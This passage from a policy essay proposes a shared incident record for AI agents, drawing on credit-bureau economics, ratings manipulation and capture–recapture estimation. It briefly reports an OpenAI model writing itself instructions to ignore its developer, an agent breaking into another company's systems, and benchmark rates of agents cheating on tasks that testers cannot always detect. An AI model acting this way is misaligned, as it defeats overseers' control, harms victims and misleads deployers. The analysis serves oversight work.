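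American lenders seem to make this calculation. Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2018), in *Economics of Voluntary Information Sharing*, found that lenders joined a commercial credit bureau when they wanted to enter markets where they did not know the borrowers. They delayed joining when secrecy protected them from competition in the markets they already served.

By this logic, suppliers should be more willing than developers to share records of AI agents. Nearly every agent that asks a lamp supplier for an account is new to it, and the supplier gives away little by describing one that misused a login. A leading developer, by contrast, has a few large rivals competing for its customers. Its reports would also reflect badly on its own product, whereas a bank's report in the model reflects badly only on the borrower.

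### Why sharing less can make borrowers more careful

Shared records can also change how borrowers behave. *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1999) compares what happens when banks share nothing, share only defaults, or share everything they know about a borrower. In the model, capable borrowers can reduce their risk of default by working harder, while the others always default. After one loan, a bank learns which kind of borrower each customer is, but other banks do not.

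Suppose 80 of 100 borrowers are capable, and 90% of those repay. The defaulters are then eight capable borrowers and 20 incapable ones. A bank that sees only the default thinks there is a 29% chance that the borrower is capable, and charges accordingly. If banks can raise money at no cost, a capable borrower has to promise these amounts for a second loan of £100:

| What banks share | After repaying the first loan | After defaulting on it |
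|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £139 | £139 |
| Defaults only | £111 | £389, or no loan |
| Everything | £111 | £111 |

A default makes the next loan more expensive only in the middle row, so capable borrowers work hardest to avoid one there. When banks share everything, other banks know that the borrower is capable and overlook the default. The cheaper second loan does not itself make borrowers work harder, because banks that share nothing make up the difference by offering cheaper first loans to compete for new customers.

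The result depends on that last assumption. In an earlier model by the same two economists, banks kept the extra profit from customers they knew well. Sharing borrowers' characteristics in that model let capable borrowers keep more of what they earned, so they worked harder.

In a record of AI agents, the "borrower" is the deployer, which can decide how careful to be. If suppliers excuse an incident because the retailer is large and well known, the retailer has less reason to prevent the next one. But Padilla and Pagano's theory does not justify hiding an agent's permissions, because it concerns characteristics that a borrower cannot change. A deployer chooses its agent's permissions and will choose safer ones if suppliers reward them.

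### What Argentine banks did before their rivals could look

Both models assume that banks share truthful information. *Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) analyses a good test of that assumption, which Argentina's central bank accidentally created in 1998.

Argentine banks had to give the central bank a rating from 1 (best) to 5 for every business borrower. Ratings of 3 and worse largely followed from missed payments, but banks could choose between 1 and 2. Their choices were informative, as 3.6% of borrowers rated 1 defaulted within six months, compared with 21% of those rated 2. The central bank showed these ratings to other banks only if the borrower owed more than $200,000 in total, because distributing data on everybody was too expensive. In April 1998 it announced that it would switch to CD-ROMs and include about 540,000 smaller borrowers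 from July.

For three months, then, banks knew that competitors would soon see their ratings of smaller borrowers but had not yet seen their competitors' ratings. Any unusual changes in those months therefore could not have come from learning other banks' ratings. Giannetti and colleagues compared 389 borrowers who owed between $150,000 and $200,000, whose ratings were about to become visible, with 1,375 who owed between $200,000 and $250,000, whose ratings were already visible.

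Banks lowered the ratings of some of their best customers. Among top-rated borrowers with only one bank, those whose ratings were about to become visible were three percentage points more likely than the comparison group to drop from 1 to 2. The usual rate of such downgrades was about 1%. The whole effect came from local banks, which knew things about their customers that outsiders did not.

Banks also gave overly favorable ratings to weak borrowers who owed money to several lenders, since a bad rating might lead the other lenders to withdraw and leave the borrower unable to repay anyone. The usual rate of moving up from 2 to 1 was 16%, and it was about nine percentage points higher for these borrowers. The two distortions made ratings worse at predicting default. Banks that marked customers down benefited, because those customers became more dependent on local banks while similar customers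 gained access to foreign ones.

The groups were small. Argentina was also heading into a recession, but that would not explain why good borrowers' ratings fell while weak borrowers' ratings rose in the same three months, and only on one side of the $200,000 line.

The central bank checked a random sample of each bank's loans every month and still did not prevent this, because nobody can prove that a loan rated 2 should have been rated 1. In an entry about an AI agent, the severity rating and the suspected cause are similarly hard to verify. A developer will be tempted to understate the severity of its own incident, and a competitor to overstate it. An access log leaves less room for distortion, so the database operator should assign severity itself, using published rules, and keep the reporting firm's opinion as a comment.

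### Reciprocity, outside reports, audits and legal duties

**Reciprocity** means that only firms that file reports may read other firms' reports. It works best when access is valuable and outsiders cannot get the information elsewhere. Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland (2016), in *Information Sharing and Lender Specialization*, found that lenders used other members' data to enter new markets, but only after joining the bureau themselves. Small lenders did most of the expanding. The rule gets firms to join but not to file everything, since a member can keep its access by reporting trivial incidents and hiding embarrassing ones. An exchange could require each member to sign a statement every month, even if it had no incidents, that it has filed all those it knows of, so that hiding one would mean signing a false statement. Urgent warnings should go to everyone at risk, whether or not they have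 filed.

**Victims and other outsiders** have less reason to hide an incident than the company whose agent caused it. The lamp supplier would report the misused login even if the retailer did not. But outsiders see only what reaches them, so they would have missed the model at OpenAI that wrote itself instructions to ignore its developer.

Audits can find unreported incidents if auditors know where to look. If one agent session in 10,000 contains an incident, a random sample of 1,000 sessions will contain none about 90% of the time. Auditors would do better to start from McGregor's analogues, such as customer complaints, security alerts and refused logins, and check which of them should have led to database entries.

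Audits also need a penalty to deter firms from hiding incidents. In the earlier example, the retailer saved an expected £70,000 by not telling a supplier about its loss. If auditors catch one hidden incident in 20, the penalty has to be about £1.4 million to outweigh that saving. An exchange can expel a member, but expulsion will rarely cost the member that much.

**A legal duty** can carry a penalty large enough to make firms report. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, has proposed requiring US companies to report the gravest events, such as deaths and disrupted infrastructure, while keeping reports of near misses voluntary. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a broad duty would burden companies and produce information of little use. He also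 thought the risk of lawsuits would make such a law hard to pass. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society replied that reporting helps companies in court because it shows that they monitored problems and fixed them. This helps only companies that did fix the problems, since a report also proves that the company knew about them.

McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, since they have collected reports of software weaknesses for decades without much political resistance. An agent breaking into another company's systems fits that category well. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of AI incident and start with voluntary reports. McGregor also points out that AI companies share an interest in good statistics, because without them the public will blame careful companies for the harm done by the least careful one. Even with that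 shared interest, each company gains by letting the others report first.

### Who owns the record, and who could capture it

The owner of a record can weaken it without falsifying anything, by defining incidents narrowly, auditing rarely or resolving disputes slowly. Owners' reasons for doing so vary.

| Owner | Example | Who could capture it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company owned by members | Early Warning Services | The largest members | Rules that suit the owners' products and limit their costs |
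| Not-for-profit funded by members | Cifas | Members as a group | Easy filing, and little weight for the people listed |
| Platform backed by a regulator | COSMIC | The government of the day, or the big banks whose expertise it needs | Less frank reports, and use for other official purposes |
| Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Hassabis's proposal | The developers that pay for it | Standards that established developers already meet |

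Early Warning Services, which seven large US banks owned as of 2025, keeps records of account misuse and runs the payment network Zelle. In December 2024 the CFPB sued the company and three of its owners, alleging among other things that banks had not told each other about known fraud on Zelle, which let fraudsters move from one bank to the next. The defendants denied wrongdoing, and the CFPB dropped the case in March 2025 before any court had ruled on it. If the allegations are true, even banks that jointly owned a fraud database did not share enough when sharing might have cost them money.

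Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the fourth arrangement in July 2026. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for a US standards body modelled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent experts and open-source representatives. Developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, passing them would become a condition of selling in the US. The proposal does not include a shared record of incidents, but such a body would be an obvious place to keep one.

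The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this funding with that of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by giving public representatives more board seats than industry has, but those representatives can also develop conflicts of interest. The article recommends that only money from outside the industry pay for writing safety standards, while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* adds that the biggest developers already have the lawyers and security staff needed for a complicated certification process, while start-ups do not.

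The federal oversight may not happen. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, says the White House plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then began planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Three companies with many incidents to report would therefore help decide what counts as an incident and choose who may audit.

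Splitting the funding between industry and outsiders would suit an incident record too. Members can pay for the database and its staff, preferably at rates fixed for several years so that no member can threaten to withhold money over an unwelcome entry. A separate group with outside funding should define incidents, choose the auditors and publish the results. This group should include deployers, victims and small developers.

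### Does sharing reduce default and fraud?

The evidence that sharing helps is fairly good for loan defaults. Jappelli and Pagano's *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* compared countries and found more bank lending and signs of fewer defaults where lenders share information, whether through private bureaus or public registries. But countries with credit bureaus may also have better courts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sharing.

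Comparisons between lenders are more convincing. American lenders joined a credit bureau at different times, which allowed Andrés Doblas-Madrid and Raoul Minetti to study the effect of joining. They found in 2013 that late payments and defaults fell after a lender joined. Alain de Janvry, Craig McIntosh and Elisabeth Sadoulet studied a Guatemalan lender to small borrowers that joined a bureau branch by branch. They also told a random group of its borrowers about the bureau. The lender benefited from better information, and benefited more when borrowers knew about the bureau, as we would expect if sharing records disciplines borrowers.

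Other results are less encouraging. *Information Sharing and Credit Rationing*, a study of credit card applications at a large Chinese bank, found that a new public registry did not make credit easier to get on average. In Argentina, some lenders cut their loans to weak borrowers before the ratings came out because they expected other lenders to do the same. Suppliers could likewise drop a deployer over its agent's record because they expect other suppliers to do so.

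All of this concerns borrowers who care about their own credit records. A thief who applies for a card in somebody else's name won't worry about that person's record, so the disciplinary effect largely disappears for identity fraud, which makes up most of Cifas's cases. Sharing can still help a bank recognise the thief, but there seems to be no public study of a fraud database with a comparison group as good as those in the studies of default.

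Consortia publish totals of losses prevented instead, such as Cifas's £2.4 billion for 2025. Such a total can be too high even if every case in it is real. Suppose a fraudster applies for a £5,000 loan at six banks, all six refuse, and each records £5,000 saved, for a total of £30,000. If only two of the banks would have approved the loan without the database, the true saving is £10,000. It is even smaller if the fraudster then gets a loan from a lender outside the database.

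An exchange for agent records could collect better evidence from the beginning. Firms will join at different times, so researchers could compare the change in each firm's incident rate after it joins with the change over the same period at firms that have not yet joined. The operator could also send routine technical advice to a random half of its members a month before the rest, and count how many in each half have the incident that the advice addresses. It should not delay urgent warnings for an experiment. With 120 members, one trial would detect only a large effect, but the operator could combine the results of many trials.

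### Three measures for an agent record

**The time from first incident to warning** should be measured from when the agent acts, not when somebody notices. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in, and the public announcement came a day later. The operator should therefore publish the time to detection separately from the times to filing and to warning, and give figures for the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median.

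One measure of whether sharing helps is how often known kinds of incident recur after a warning. If agents still misuse logins from shared mailboxes six months after a warning, either members have not acted on it or the advice was bad. The operator needs a rate as well as a count. McGregor told Bloomberg Government that people trust aviation partly because governments know how safe flying is per mile. For agents, the rate could be per hour of running time or per tool call. If repeat incidents rise from 100 to 150 while agents run three times as many hours, the hourly rate has halved.

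The **share of entries overturned** should be read alongside the share of disputes that succeed. If members file 1,000 entries, listed parties dispute 50, and reviewers overturn 30, then only 3% of entries are overturned, but 60% of disputes succeed, and many of the 950 undisputed entries may be wrong too. By checking a random sample of those entries, the operator could learn whether the 3% reflects accurate entries or a procedure that discourages disputes.

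### Estimating the incidents that nobody reported

None of these measures covers incidents missing from the record, but a method called capture–recapture can estimate how many there are. Biologists use it to count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching more and seeing how many have marks. The method also works with two lists of incidents.

Suppose members' own reports list 40 incidents in a year, victims' reports list 30, and 12 incidents appear on both lists. Members reported 12 of the victims' 30, or 40%. If they reported the same proportion of all incidents, their 40 are 40% of the total, which is therefore 100:

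*N* = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 of an estimated 100 are missing from both. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small, and a standard 95% range for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
- The operator matches entries correctly. If it misses three of the 12 matches, the estimate rises to 133.
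- Appearing on one list does not make an incident more or less likely to appear on the other. Two databases that both rely on news stories would fail this test.
- On at least one of the lists, every incident has the same chance of appearing.

The last assumption is the least realistic, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to reach both lists. Suppose there are really 180 incidents, 30 conspicuous and 150 quiet. Members report 20 of each kind, and victims report 15 of each. By chance alone, about ten of the conspicuous incidents and two of the quiet ones would appear on both lists. The operator sees 40 incidents from members, 30 from victims and 12 on both lists, just as before, and concludes that there were 100 incidents instead of 180. Calculating separately for each group gives the right answers, (20 × 15) / 10 = 30 conspicuous incidents and (20 × 15) / 2 = 150 quiet ones.

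Even then, the method misses incidents that can't reach either list, such as data theft that neither the deployer nor the victim can detect. The estimate is most useful for following trends. If members' reports rise from 40% to 60% of the estimated total, members are probably reporting more honestly, and a rise in the number of entries is then a good sign.

### Why counts of reports cannot rank developers

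A count of entries by developer, like a count from METR's list, partly reflects how much each company discloses. Independent tests suggest how badly such a count could mislead customers. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the work. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models and keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them.

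| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the figures for Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the last Google model. Google's three models range from 8% to nearly 63%, so a customer would learn little about the model it plans to use from even an accurate average for Google.

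Suppose that two developers' agents each perform 10,000 tasks and cheat at the rates of GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. The first developer's agents cheat 80 times and the second's 5,090 times. If the first developer monitors its agents well and reports half the cases, it files 40 entries. If the second notices and reports one case in 200, it files about 25. A customer who counted entries would choose the second developer, whose agents cheat about 64 times as often. These reporting rates are invented, but the second developer would look safer whenever its reporting rate was less than about one sixty-fourth of the first's.

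A single independent test is not enough for a ranking either. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, gives the rates from AISI's July cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's three models tried to cheat in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Anthropic's two in 7.8% and 9.1%. Gray Swan's results put the two companies in the opposite order. The models, tasks and definitions of cheating differed, so both results may be right.

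The number of cases of cheating that testers find also depends on how they look. The British institute found that neither asking models whether they had cheated nor reading their reasoning revealed every case. NIST, which has searched its own past tests for cheating, warns that its figures reflect what its search tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

Tests also cannot replace incident reports, because cheating on a set task is not the same as breaking into a company, and a deployer's instructions and permissions can change how a model behaves. Tests and reports are most useful together. The exchange should start its audits with developers that have filed almost no reports even though many deployers use their models and those models cheat often in several independent tests.
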